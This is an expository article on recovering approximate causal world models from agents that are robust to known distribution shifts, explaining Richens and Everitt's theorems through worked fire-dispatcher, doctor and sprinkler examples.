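# Extracting Approximate Causal World Models from Agents That Are Robust to Known Distribution Shifts

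## What is to be extracted and from what kind of agent

A causal world model describes an environment in a way that lets one predict both what an observer will tend to see and what will happen if someone changes part of it. Researchers have long suspected that anything able to control a system well must have a causal model of it. The "good regulator theorem" that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 doesn't prove this, though many people read it that way. As Richens and Everitt pointed out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent chooses well under a large, known family of changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent here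 is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a score, including an image classifier or a doctor.

People want to extract these models to predict what an agent will do in new situations and to find its false beliefs. For example, Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) describes a delivery drone that sets its pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. People also hope to learn about the systems themselves, since a network may control a plasma or predict a protein's shape well without anyone understanding how.

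### Causal Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles in which each node is a variable and each variable has a probability table given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. Take three yes-or-no variables: fire (F), smoke (S) and an alarm (A), with the graph F → S → A. Then

P(f, s, a) = P(f) · P(s | f) · P(a | s).

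Suppose fires break out in 10% of cases. Smoke appears in 90% of cases with a fire and in 10% of cases without one. The alarm sounds 80% of the time when there is smoke and 5% of the time when there isn't.

So far this is bookkeeping about probabilities. The network becomes causal when each table also describes a mechanism, the process by which a variable gets its value from its direct causes. *Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012) calls these processes autonomous: the random variation in one is independent of the variation in the others. Someone can therefore tamper with one mechanism and leave the rest running. That assumption yields the truncated factorisation formula. To find the distribution after forcing the variables X to the values x, written do(X = x), delete the tables of the forced variables and multiply what remains:

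P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over every variable Vᵢ outside X,

where paᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's parents. Any state of affairs that contradicts x gets probability zero.

If somebody switches on a smoke machine, S = 1 whether or not there is a fire. The formula then gives P(f, a | do(S = 1)) = P(f) · P(a | S = 1), so the chance of a fire stays at 10%. Merely seeing smoke, by contrast, raises the chance of fire to 50%, because smoke occurs in 18% of all cases and half of those have a fire.

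A second network, F ← S → A, reproduces all of these correlations. It reverses the arrow between fire and smoke and keeps the alarm's table. Smoke appears in 18% of cases, and the probability of fire is 50% when smoke is present and about 1.2% when it is absent. The joint distribution over the three variables is the same in both networks, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish them. Turning on the smoke machine also makes the alarm sound 80% of the time in both. But in the second network it raises the probability of fire to 50%, because smoke causes fire in that network.

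In general, observational data fix a causal graph only up to its Markov equivalence class. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe this class as the set of graphs with the same links, ignoring direction, and the same "v-structures", places where two unlinked causes point into one effect. Both fire networks belong to the same class. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a broader version, the causal hierarchy theorem, in 2022. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) restates it, observational data leave interventional quantities underdetermined for almost all causal models. The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a constant-length description can answer every observational question, but answering the interventional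 ones takes a number of bits that grows quadratically. It concludes that training a system to predict observations need not, in the worst case, make it competent about interventions.

### The changes an agent has to cope with

The smoke machine is a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at a value and cuts it off from its causes. A soft intervention replaces a variable's probability table with another one, possibly giving the variable different parents. Soft interventions are awkward to use when discovering the graph, because some of them make sense only if the graph is already known. For example, making fire depend on smoke is valid in F ← S → A, but it would create a loop in F → S → A.

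Richens and Everitt therefore restrict themselves to local interventions, which replace a variable's value by a function of that same value and consult nothing else. The new table is

P(vᵢ | paᵢ; σ) = Σ P(vᵢ′ | paᵢ), summed over all vᵢ′ with f(vᵢ′) = vᵢ,

where σ names the intervention and f is the function. If f is constant, this is a hard intervention. Shifting an object a fixed distance in an image is local too. So is crossing the alarm's wires so that it sounds exactly when it would have stayed silent: the alarm then sounds 20% of the time with smoke and 95% of the time without. It still depends on smoke, just the other way round, and nobody needed to know the graph to describe the change.

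The last interventions in the family are mixtures, which perform σ₁ with probability p₁, σ₂ with probability p₂ and so on. The resulting distribution is the average of the separate interventions' distributions, weighted by these probabilities. If someone runs the smoke machine with probability q and otherwise clears the air completely, the alarm sounds with probability 0.05 + 0.75q. Adding random noise to a measurement is a mixture of translations. Mixtures can produce any distribution over the environment's variables, because one can force every variable to a chosen value and mix the resulting states in any proportions.

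Richens and Everitt also let the tester mask some of the agent's inputs. They count this as a local intervention, although it changes what the agent sees rather than the environment. The family excludes new variables, changes to the agent's goal, and selection effects, such as an archive that keeps records only of buildings where the alarm went off. It is still very large, because an agent has to do well under interventions on every environment variable, including ones it never observes. Richens and Everitt list this requirement as a limitation of their result.

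### Decisions, regret and the policy oracle

A causal influence diagram extends the network to include an agent. It is a causal Bayesian network with three kinds of variables. Chance variables belong to the environment. A decision variable has no fixed probability table, because the agent supplies the table. A utility variable is the score, a known function of its parents. The chance variables must include every common cause of the others, though the agent need not observe all of them.

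The agent is a fire dispatcher who hears the alarm and decides whether to send an engine. The utility is −1 for sending an engine to a building with no fire, −5 for leaving a fire unattended, and 0 otherwise. The environment is F → S → A as before. The task is "unmediated", meaning that the decision does not affect the chance variables that the utility depends on, since sending an engine does not change whether a fire has already broken out. The 2024 theorems assume that the task is unmediated.

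A policy, π(d | pa_D), gives the probability of each decision d for each observation pa_D the agent might make. With these utilities, an engine is worth sending when the chance of fire exceeds one in six. The chance is 39% if the alarm sounds and 3% if it doesn't, so the best policy is to send an engine only when the alarm sounds, which gives an expected utility of −0.25. Regret, δ, is how far a policy's expected utility falls below that of the best policy for the same environment. A dispatcher who never sends an engine has an expected utility of −0.5, and therefore a regret of 0.25.

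The theorems treat the agent as a policy oracle, a function that takes any intervention σ in a family Σ and returns the policy the agent would use under σ. The oracle is δ-optimal if its regret is at most δ under every σ in Σ, which is a worst-case condition. The definition does not specify how the agent arrives at its policies, so it covers systems with very different training and architectures.

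### What "known" means

In a known shift family, the agent receives a label σ identifying the current shift and adapts without retraining. Its policy, π(d | pa_D, σ), takes this label as an extra input. For example, the dispatcher gets a note reading "smoke machine on" and must act on it without first trying a few dispatches and watching the results.

The note describes the change but not its consequences, so an agent needs causal knowledge to work them out. Suppose two dispatchers both know the exact joint distribution of fire, smoke and alarm. One believes that fire causes smoke. She reasons that the machine gives her no evidence about fire, puts the chance of fire at 10%, and keeps her engines at home, which is the best policy and averages −0.5. The other believes that smoke causes fire, puts the chance at 50%, and sends an engine every time. He averages −0.9, a regret of 0.4. The observed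 correlations could not have shown them which direction was right. Richens and Everitt likewise point out that where labels cause features, a classifier that adapts optimally to known shifts in both must have learned the direction of causation, which in general cannot be recovered from the original data.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that was unfamiliar on her old ward. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment with random decisions, so to keep making good ones she must know how the treatment affects diseases, and how the diseases relate to each other and to symptoms. A thermostat is at the other extreme. Levine observes that if it is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it turns up the cooling whenever the temperature drops, which makes the room colder. It regulates temperature only while the mechanisms around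 it stay the same, so the theorems give no reason to think it has a model of them.

Assuming that the agent is told which shift has occurred makes the result stronger, because the result then also covers agents that are not told. This matters because real shifts seldom come with labels. Suppose an agent achieves low regret across the whole family of shifts without a label. If it were given the label and ignored it, its behaviour would not change, and it would handle known shifts equally well. So it must already have whatever knowledge the known-shift task requires. The same argument applies to an agent that guesses the shift from its observations and acts on the guess. Adapting to unknown shifts therefore requires everything that adapting to known ones does, and generally more.

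The argument requires the unlabelled agent to meet the regret bound, which is often impossible. A dispatcher who hears the alarm but doesn't know whether the smoke machine is running must use one policy for both situations. Following the alarm is best on ordinary days but has a regret of 0.32 when the machine is on. Never sending an engine is best when the machine is on but has a regret of 0.25 on ordinary days. The best compromise is to send an engine to a bit under half of all alarms, which still leaves a regret of about 0.14 in both situations.

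An unlabelled agent needs time to work out which environment it is in. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the planner therefore keeps a joint belief over the state of the world and the shift in force. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent's memory must sometimes carry information about a shift that is hidden and stays fixed through an episode. Suppose two shifts demand incompatible actions at the same observed state, and any near-optimal policy has a fair chance of reaching that state. An agent close enough to optimal under both shifts must then have different distributions over its memory contents there, because it acts on its memory and its goal, and identical memories would produce identical actions. The known-shift theorems do not supply this conclusion about internal state. However, memory that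 tells two environments apart need not contain a model of either, and Yamin and colleagues need further assumptions about what the memory can predict to show that the environment's dynamics are decodable from it.

### Three things called a world model

The term "world model" is overloaded. Kori and Russo complain that researchers have used it for next-observation predictors, simulators, learned state abstractions and the implicit knowledge in large generative models. We need to distinguish three meanings here.

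One kind of world model is a representation of the current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model as a simplified image of the world that a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute from a network's internal activations. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the raw input. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions. If the dispatcher were a neural network, a world model in this sense might be a direction in its activations that tracks whether the building is on fire.

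In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, "world model" usually means a predictor of the next state given the present state and an action. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up by Richens and Everitt with David Abel, uses the term this way. It covers agents that generalise to new goals in a fixed environment, whereas the 2024 paper covers agents with a fixed goal in changing environments.

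The remaining sense, and the one this subject is mainly about, is the causal model of mechanisms defined above. A next-state predictor can fall short of it in two ways. First, its predictions may not describe the effects of actions. If the records come from a city that sends engines mostly to the worst fires, for reasons the records omit, a predictor will learn that engines precede burnt-out buildings. Kori and Russo give the conditions under which "what follows action a" can be read as "what a brings about". The main condition is that the actions in the data were random or that nothing unmeasured influenced both action and outcome. Second, even a predictor that gets the effects of actions right may not show how the parts of a single state cause one another. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) notes this limit for the transition models that its own theorem recovers. A perfect forecast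 of the building's condition a minute from now need not reveal whether, within the present minute, the fire caused the smoke or the reverse.

### Information in the policy, representation in the network

Richens and Everitt say that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model. More precisely, they claim that its policy is informationally equivalent to one. We can use the policy to answer any question about correlations or interventions that we could answer with the model, approximately if the agent has some regret and exactly if it has none. An outsider who knows the utility function and can query the policy under every shift can therefore reconstruct the model. It is a further claim that the agent's network contains such a model and uses it to make decisions. Levine's survey notes that the theorem leaves open how the model is represented inside the agent, and whether it is represented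 there at all.

An agent's behaviour can determine a causal graph even if the agent doesn't represent one. For example, a dispatcher could have a manual that lists, for each pair of interventions, the proportions at which the right decision changes. He looks up each answer, so he always decides correctly, and his decisions determine the causal graph. But the manual contains no graph, and he has never thought about what causes what, though whoever compiled the manual presumably did. Li and colleagues use a similar case to justify looking at internals: a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Savage's representation theorem is an older example from decision theory. It shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected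 utility under some set of beliefs, but it doesn't show how the agent actually makes those choices.

The difference matters most for the first use of these models, predicting what an agent will do in new situations. Behavioural extraction, which recovers a model from choices alone, yields the same model for two networks with the same policy across the whole shift family. If one network works by something like the manual and the other by reasoning over a graph, they may behave differently as soon as a situation falls outside the family. Finding out which is which requires internal extraction, which recovers a model from activations and weights. Its tools include probes, which test whether a variable can be read off the activations, and interchange interventions, which test whether the network uses what the probe found.

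## The proof that choices under known shifts determine a causal model

Richens and Everitt proved their result by giving a procedure. An outsider asks the agent what it would do under a series of chosen shifts, notes where its decision changes, and computes the environment's causal model from the answers. The procedure finds each probability in the model in much the same way that bets reveal a gambler's beliefs. A gambler who takes a bet at three to one but refuses it at two to one must think the chance of winning is between a quarter and a third.

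### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers agents with no regret, which return an optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all causal influence diagrams that meet two assumptions, these policies determine the causal graph and joint probabilities of all ancestors of the utility, which are the variables with a path of arrows to the score. In the fire example, the alarm is an ancestor because it affects the dispatcher's decision, which affects the score. Soot on the ceiling is not an ancestor if nobody looks at it or is scored on it, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

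Theorem 2 allows the agent a regret of up to δ under every shift. Its policies then determine an approximate model, in which each probability satisfies

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where P′ is the recovered table and P the true one. The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some of the true arrows.

Theorem 3 is the converse. A causal model that includes all common causes is enough to compute an optimal policy for any utility function over its variables and any soft intervention. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the regret of the resulting policies grows linearly in ε. Together the theorems imply that good policies for one task under all the shifts contain enough information to solve every other task over the same variables. For instance, an outsider could use the fire dispatcher's choices to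 work out what an insurer should charge to cover smoke damage.

The theorems rest on several conditions:

- The task is unmediated, as the dispatcher's is. Richens and Everitt adopted this condition mainly to simplify the proofs, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since extended the result to mediated tasks.
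- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, a condition called domain dependence. If one policy were best whatever the probabilities, an agent could follow it without knowing anything about them. The condition also implies that no single decision is best in every state, and that the agent doesn't observe everything relevant to its score.
- The extractor knows the list of chance variables and the utility function.
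- The agent's policy is available, and meets the regret bound, for all mixtures of local interventions on all the chance variables, including those that mask some of the agent's observations.

The words "almost all" exclude environments with exact coincidences. Each excluded environment satisfies a polynomial equation in its probabilities and payoffs, so these environments have zero volume in the space of those parameters. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes another variable's variance but not its mean, when only the mean matters for expected utility. Changing the first variable then leaves the best decision the same. An environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Toy environments built by hand need more care, because people tend to choose round numbers and symmetries, which can produce exact ties.

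### Reading a probability from a switch point

Suppose the extractor is used to learn about an intervention σ, and let d₁ be the agent's decision under σ. The extractor uses the utility function to find a state of the world in which d₁ is not the best decision. Domain dependence guarantees that such a state exists. Let σ′ be the intervention that sets every variable to its value in that state, and let d₂ be the best decision there.

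Now mix the two, performing σ with probability q and σ′ with probability 1 − q. Write Δ₁ for the expected utility of d₂ minus that of d₁ under σ, and Δ₂ for the same difference under σ′. The extractor doesn't know Δ₁, except that it is negative. Δ₂ is positive and follows directly from the utility function. Under the mixture, d₂ beats d₁ by

q·Δ₁ + (1 − q)·Δ₂.

This is a straight line in q that falls from Δ₂ at q = 0 to Δ₁ at q = 1. It crosses zero once, at the switch point

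q* = Δ₂ / (Δ₂ − Δ₁).

An optimal agent chooses d₂ below q* and d₁ above it. So the extractor can find q* by watching the agent, and then solve for the unknown quantity:

Δ₁ = −Δ₂ · (1 − q*) / q*.

The paper's Appendix B, an informal overview of the proof, mistakenly puts d₁ below the switch point and d₂ above it. The formal proof places them correctly.

With more than two possible decisions, each decision's expected utility is a straight line in q, and an optimal agent chooses the decision whose line is highest. Once it stops choosing a decision, it never returns to it, because two distinct straight lines cross at most once. The extractor therefore looks for the value of q at which the agent stops choosing decisions that are best under σ′.

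To locate q*, Richens and Everitt draw values of q at random between 0 and 1 and compute the fraction of draws on which the agent chooses d₂. That fraction converges to q*. For a perfectly consistent agent, repeatedly halving the interval would be quicker, and would find the switch point to within a thousandth in ten questions.

### A worked example

Richens and Everitt suggest a setting in which a doctor decides whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have either of two diseases, X and Y. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but it is possible to intervene on them, for example by curing one. Suppose the drug brings relief worth 0 to a patient with neither disease, 1 to a patient with X alone, 4 to a patient with Y alone and 5 to a patient with both, and that giving it costs 2. Withholding it pays 0. Giving it therefore pays:

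| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | −2 | +2 |
| X = 1 | −1 | +3 |

In the true environment, half the patients have X, which raises the probability of Y from 0.2 under do(X = 0) to 0.7 under do(X = 1). The extractor is given the payoffs, but not these probabilities or which disease causes the other. The doctor chooses optimally, making one decision for the whole ward.

Start with do(X = 0), which cures everyone of X. The drug now pays 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.2 on average, so the doctor withholds it. The extractor needs a state in which giving it is better, and picks X = 0, Y = 1, where it pays +2. When the doctor faces do(X = 0) with probability q and do(X = 0, Y = 1) otherwise, giving the drug pays

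−1.2q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3.2q.

She gives it until q reaches 0.625 and withholds it after that. From this the extractor recovers Δ₁ = −2 × 0.375 / 0.625 = −1.2. If p is the probability of Y when X is absent, the drug pays −2(1 − p) + 2p = −2 + 4p. Setting this equal to −1.2 gives p = 0.2, which is correct. (Someone who followed Appendix B to the letter would count the wrong decision, take the switch point to be 0.375, and arrive at a probability of minus one third.)

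Under do(X = 1), giving the drug has an average utility of 1.8, so the doctor gives it. The extractor mixes this intervention, with weight q, with do(X = 1, Y = 0), under which giving the drug has a utility of −1. The doctor switches decisions where 1.8q − (1 − q) = 0, at q = 0.357, and the same algebra as before gives a probability of 0.7 that Y = 1. So changing X changes the probability that Y = 1.

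It remains to check whether changing Y changes the probability of X. The extractor repeats the steps under do(Y = 0) and do(Y = 1):

| Intervention studied | Doctor's decision | Mixed with | Switch point | Probability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | withhold | do(X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.625 | P(Y = 1) = 0.2 |
| do(X = 1) | give | do(X = 1, Y = 0) | 0.357 | P(Y = 1) = 0.7 |
| do(Y = 0) | withhold | do(X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.571 | P(X = 1) = 0.5 |
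| do(Y = 1) | give | do(X = 0, Y = 0) | 0.444 | P(X = 1) = 0.5 |

X is equally common whether an intervention makes Y absent or present, so the arrow runs from X to Y. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution: 40% of patients have neither disease, 10% have only Y, 15% have only X and 35% have both.

Medical records would look identical in a second hospital where the same percentages hold but Y causes X. There, curing X does nothing to Y, which stays at its overall rate of 45%. The drug would yield −0.2 under do(X = 0), and an optimal doctor would switch at 0.909 instead of 0.625. The direction of causation can therefore be inferred from her choices, even though the records are the same.

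The example also shows why the extractor must know the utility function. Another doctor might count the cost of the drug as 3 instead of 2 and work where 60% of patients without X have Y. She would also switch at 0.625 in the mixture of do(X = 0) and do(X = 0, Y = 1). An extractor that assumed she had the first doctor's payoffs would estimate the probability as 0.2 instead of 0.6.

### Working upstream from the utility

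With more variables, the proof uses "leave-one-out" interventions, which fix every variable except one. The remaining variable then depends only on its parents, whose values are fixed, so its distribution is one row of its probability table. To test whether Cⱼ is a parent of Cᵢ, the extractor changes the fixed value of Cⱼ, keeps the others the same, and checks whether the distribution of Cᵢ changes.

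But the agent's choices depend only on expected utility, and many variables affect utility indirectly, so the proof works by induction. It starts with the variables that directly affect utility, which the extractor can identify because the utility function is known. It then moves to their parents, their parents' parents and so on.

Take a chain Cₖ → … → C₁ → U, and suppose the extractor already has the tables for C₁ up to Cₖ₋₁. To find the table for Cₖ, the extractor masks all the agent's observations, fixes every variable outside the chain, and lets the chain run. If Cₖ has several possible values there are too many unknowns, so the extractor also applies a local intervention to it. This leaves one chosen value c′ alone and turns every other value into a single alternative, c″. Cₖ now behaves like a yes-or-no variable with one unknown probability, p. The difference in expected utility between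 two decisions is

Q = p·β(c′) + (1 − p)·β(c″),

where β(c) is the difference when Cₖ has the value c. The extractor gets Q from a switch point and works out both β values from the tables further down the chain. Hence

p = (Q − β(c″)) / (β(c′) − β(c″)).

In the doctor's case, the utility depends directly on Y, so the β values are just payoffs, and the calculation is (−1.2 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.2.

Other variables affect the score only through what the agent observes. The fire dispatcher's alarm is one of these. Masking it would remove its only influence, so the extractor leaves it visible and asks what the dispatcher does when she hears it. Recall that sending an engine costs 1 if there is no fire, while failing to send one to a fire costs 5. Suppose that with probability q someone runs the smoke machine in a building with no fire and leaves the alarm to work normally. Otherwise there is a fire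 and someone forces the alarm to sound. If a is the chance that smoke sets off the alarm, a dispatcher who hears it is indifferent when

−1 · q · a + 5(1 − q) = 0.

The factor a appears because hearing the alarm is evidence about which of the two situations she is in. With a = 0.8, she stops sending an engine at q = 0.862, and the extractor can solve for a from that value of q. Once the extractor has the alarm's table, it can find the table for smoke.

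The most surprising part of the result is that one agent's responses to interventions determine how hidden variables affect one another. The extractor observes only the agent's decision, and never measures fire, smoke or disease.

### How regret blurs the model

An agent with some regret doesn't have to switch at exactly the right place. It may choose the worse decision whenever the loss is at most δ, so its observed switch point, q̃, can lie anywhere in the range

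q*(1 − δ/Δ₂) ≤ q̃ ≤ q*(1 + δ/Δ₂).

Suppose the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1, which is 2% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. Under do(X = 0), she can then switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656. The extractor, who treats the switching point as exact, recovers a probability between about 0.16 and 0.24 instead of 0.2. Doubling a small regret roughly doubles the possible error, which is the linear growth described in Theorem 2.

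The error can still grow steeply with regret, though. With the same regret of 0.1, the recovered probability of X can range from 0.32 to 0.67 under do(Y = 0), and from 0.29 to 0.74 under do(Y = 1). These ranges are wide because X matters less to the doctor. Having Y raises the drug's payoff by 4, but having X raises it by only 1, and the formula for p divides by this increase. An agent can therefore have low regret even if it is imprecise about variables that hardly affect its score. Errors also pass up the chain, because the β values for each variable depend on the tables recovered before it. Richens and Everitt show that the total error stays proportional to δ when δ is small, but they don't work out how quickly it builds up over a long chain.

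These errors also make the extractor miss weak causal links. It can compute upper and lower bounds for each probability, and it draws an arrow from Cⱼ to Cᵢ only if the ranges for the probability of Cᵢ before and after changing Cⱼ don't overlap. In the doctor example, the probability of Y is between about 0.16 and 0.24 without X and between about 0.63 and 0.77 with it, so the extractor draws the arrow from X to Y. If X had raised the probability of Y only from 0.2 to 0.22, the ranges would have overlapped and the extractor would have left the arrow out. The rule never adds a false arrow, and it misses only true arrows whose effect is of the same order as the regret.

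*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reconstructs the argument line by line, finds three further conditions that Theorem 2 seems to assume without stating them. The agent's policy must be deterministic, its regret must be small after every observation and not just on average, and its switch points must be the optimal ones, slightly displaced.

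The condition on observations looks dispensable. The proof bounds the loss after weighting it by how often the observation occurs, so a bound on average regret is enough, even though a mistake after a rare observation adds little to that average. The condition on displaced switch points also adds little when there are only two decisions. A deterministic agent might flip back and forth near q*, but only within the permitted range, and counting its choices still gives a number in that range.

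The assumption that the agent is deterministic matters more. If the doctor makes the wrong choice at random 1% of the time under every shift, her regret is tiny. But the published algorithm counts a value of q towards d₂ only if the agent has no chance of choosing anything that is worse under σ′, so it would count nothing and put the switch point at zero. One could fix this by counting the decision she makes more than half the time. Making a wrong decision that often gives her a regret of at least half the gap between the two options, so the possible range for the switch point doubles in width and the theorem still holds with a worse constant.

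### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 environments like the doctor's, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They drew the probabilities, payoffs and direction of the arrow at random. The simulated agent computed the optimal decision for each shift, but chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the regret bound.

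Richens and Everitt measured regret as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. When the bound was 30% of that difference, the procedure still found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with half for guessing. On the doctor's ordinary ward, giving the drug has an expected utility 0.3 higher than withholding it, so her regret of 0.1 is close to this 30% bound. As the bound rose, the errors in the graph and in the recovered probabilities both appeared to grow less than proportionally. In a few environments, sampling error produced probability estimates below 0 or above 1, and Richens and Everitt replaced these results with random guesses.

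The simulation confirms that the algebra works and that typical errors are smaller than the worst case. It doesn't test whether any trained system meets the premises, because the simulated agent computed its choices from the true model. The task was also easy for causal discovery because there were only two variables, an arrow always connected them, and the extractor knew the exact payoffs.

### Older results about models and control

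Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem reaches a similar conclusion, and Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of it. The older theorem concerns just one optimal regulator, while the newer one covers every agent that meets the regret bound. The newer theorem also specifies what kind of model an agent's policy determines and relates the model's accuracy to the agent's performance.

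The difference comes from testing the agent in many environments. For a dispatcher who works in only one, the optimal policy is to send an engine when the alarm sounds, whether fire causes smoke or smoke causes fire, because the observed probabilities are the same either way. So no one could infer the direction of causation from her optimal decisions in that environment alone.

Observations almost never determine the answers to all questions about interventions (the causal hierarchy theorem), but optimal policies under the shift family almost always do (Theorem 1). The results are compatible because the policies already contain interventional information. For example, a policy for "smoke machine on" is an answer to a question about an intervention. In a talk on the paper, Everitt summarised Theorem 1 as an equivalence between knowing the best policy for one task under every shift and knowing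 the effect of every intervention.

Neither theorem implies the other. The hierarchy theorem shows that observations are insufficient for a complete causal model, but an agent might not have needed one to choose well. It could have relied on some other regularity, as deep learning systems often seem to. Earlier work on transferring causal knowledge between environments assumed that all of an agent's background assumptions take the form of a causal graph. Richens and Everitt avoided that assumption because it would have built the need for causal knowledge into the premises.

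Together, the two theorems limit what training can achieve. If an agent has learned only from observations, and nothing else about the environment reveals the direction of causation, then it can't reliably choose well under all the shifts, because a policy that did so would contain information that the training data lacked. As Richens and Everitt put it, the transfer learning problem "contains a hidden causal discovery problem". A little extra data may be enough to solve it. If labels cause features, for example, intervening on the labels changes how often each feature occurs, so even unlabelled examples from the new environment can reveal the direction.

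### Is the shift family too large?

No real agent is robust to every mixture of interventions on every variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt concede this, but argue that a looser regret bound makes only some of the causal relations unrecoverable, so they expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to still yield part of the model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes an assumption at least as strong. It also defines an agent as a policy oracle, and calls the agent "robustly capable" only if its policy is optimal under every shift.

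The reply is partly right. The procedure doesn't use most of the family. Recovering the doctor's model took four interventions, each mixed with one other, and no translations, added noise or masking. An agent that handled only those mixtures well would have given the same answer.

Some reductions in the family of shifts lose far more information than others. Suppose the doctor handles every shift in X perfectly, and nobody ever intervenes on Y. She withholds the drug under do(X = 0), gives it under do(X = 1), and switches when a mixture contains 60% do(X = 0). Suppose that in another ward X has no effect on Y, and 40% of patients have Y regardless of X. The best decision in that ward matches hers for every mixture of shifts in X, so the extractor can't determine from her behaviour whether X causes Y. The extractor still learns that the drug is worth more to patients with X, which fits the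 expectation that smaller families yield partial knowledge. But the missing part may be the causal arrow itself, and Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee which parts of the model remain.

Another difficulty remains even with the full family. The procedure gets its information from decisions close to a switch point, where the agent loses least by being wrong, so training that rewards the agent for its score does very little to correct them. An agent can therefore perform well by any ordinary standard and still yield an imprecise model, just as the doctor's decisions gave only an imprecise estimate of the probability of X.

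### Is it artificial to tell the agent the shift?

Real agents learn about changes through their senses, which are part of the environment and can be affected by the same changes. The policy oracle instead receives a correct description of the shift without having to sense it.

Richens and Everitt answer that an agent could always ignore the description. This covers only agents that meet the regret bound without a description, and the dispatcher who didn't know about the smoke machine could not keep her regret low. An agent that estimates the shift from experience has a related problem, because the procedure relies on small differences in the mixing proportion. If the doctor had to estimate q from the records of 100 earlier patients, she would typically be off by about 0.05, which would move her switch point by more than a regret of 0.1 allows.

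Without the label, the extractor has no input to vary, so Yamin and colleagues study the agent's memory instead of its policy. Their theorem also gives a condition under which the memory must distinguish two environments that require different actions at a shared state. The agent's shortfall from optimal must be less than half the product of three numbers: the chance of reaching that state, a discount for how late the agent reaches it, and the loss from acting wrongly there.

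The known-shift assumption is more natural for some agents than for others. One can tell a doctor, or a system that takes instructions in words, that 60% of the patients on a ward have had a certain treatment, but one can't tell a thermostat anything like that. Even for agents that understand words, the extractor has to assume that the agent interprets the description as intended, because otherwise the procedure would treat a misunderstanding of the shift as a belief about the environment.

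### How many questions would it take?

The theorems assume that the extractor can query the agent's exact policy as often as needed. Levine poses the practical version as an open problem (MAIS-02 in his collection), in which each query returns only a single action sampled from the policy. The causal influence diagram is finite, with binary variables and a known utility function, and the agent's regret is at most δ under every local intervention. Levine asks how many queries it takes to determine the graph and estimate every probability to within η, and how that number depends on δ.

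Even if the doctor plays optimally, 1,000 random values of q locate a switch point only to within a standard error of about 0.015. For do(X = 0), this gives an error of about 0.02 in the probability of Y, which is good enough for most purposes. For do(Y = 1), it gives an error of about 0.16 in the probability of X, for the same reason that regret made the estimate of X so imprecise. Reducing that error to 0.02 by random sampling would take over 60,000 queries. Repeatedly halving the interval would take far fewer queries with a consistent agent, but a single random mistake early on would lead the search to the wrong place.

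More queries can't remove the error caused by regret. If the doctor consistently switches at 0.656, the extractor will recover 0.24 however many times it repeats the question. So η can't be made arbitrarily small for a fixed δ, and a full answer to the problem would have to include how small it can get.

The proof's method also needs more switch points as the number of variables grows. If all n yes-or-no variables directly affect the utility, it needs one switch point for each variable under every setting of the others, or n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ in total. That is 4 for the doctor's two variables and more than ten million for 20 variables. A procedure that used the fact that most variables have few parents might need fewer, but the proof doesn't give one.

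Levine suggests starting with two-variable diagrams, where one can compute exactly which models are consistent with the agent's observed behaviour. One can then measure how much worse the procedure's answers get when it has to estimate the switch points from samples.

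## Proofs and tests for agents whose actions change the world

Richens and Everitt proved their first theorem only for unmediated tasks such as the dispatcher's and the doctor's. But in most control tasks, the decision changes the conditions that determine its payoff. A thermostat changes the temperature, and a self-driving car alters the traffic around it. Two lines of work extend the theorem to agents like these. Ceriscioli and Mohan kept the known shifts and let the decision affect the environment. Richens, Everitt and their colleagues varied the agent's goal instead of shifting the environment.

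### Why a sprinkler breaks the first proof

*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) gives the example of a smart sprinkler whose controller knows the month but not whether it will rain. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler affect whether the lawn is humid. The controller gains utility if the lawn is humid and loses utility if it wastes water. This task is mediated because the decision affects utility through the lawn as well as directly. In an unmediated task, the only directed path from the decision to the utility is the arrow between them.

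Because of this path, the switch-point calculation no longer works as it did for the doctor. Giving the painkiller didn't change a patient's chance of having each disease, so each switch point gave one equation with one unknown. Turning on the sprinkler does change the lawn's chance of being humid, so there are two unknowns, the chance with the sprinkler on and the chance with it off, but a switch point still gives only one equation.

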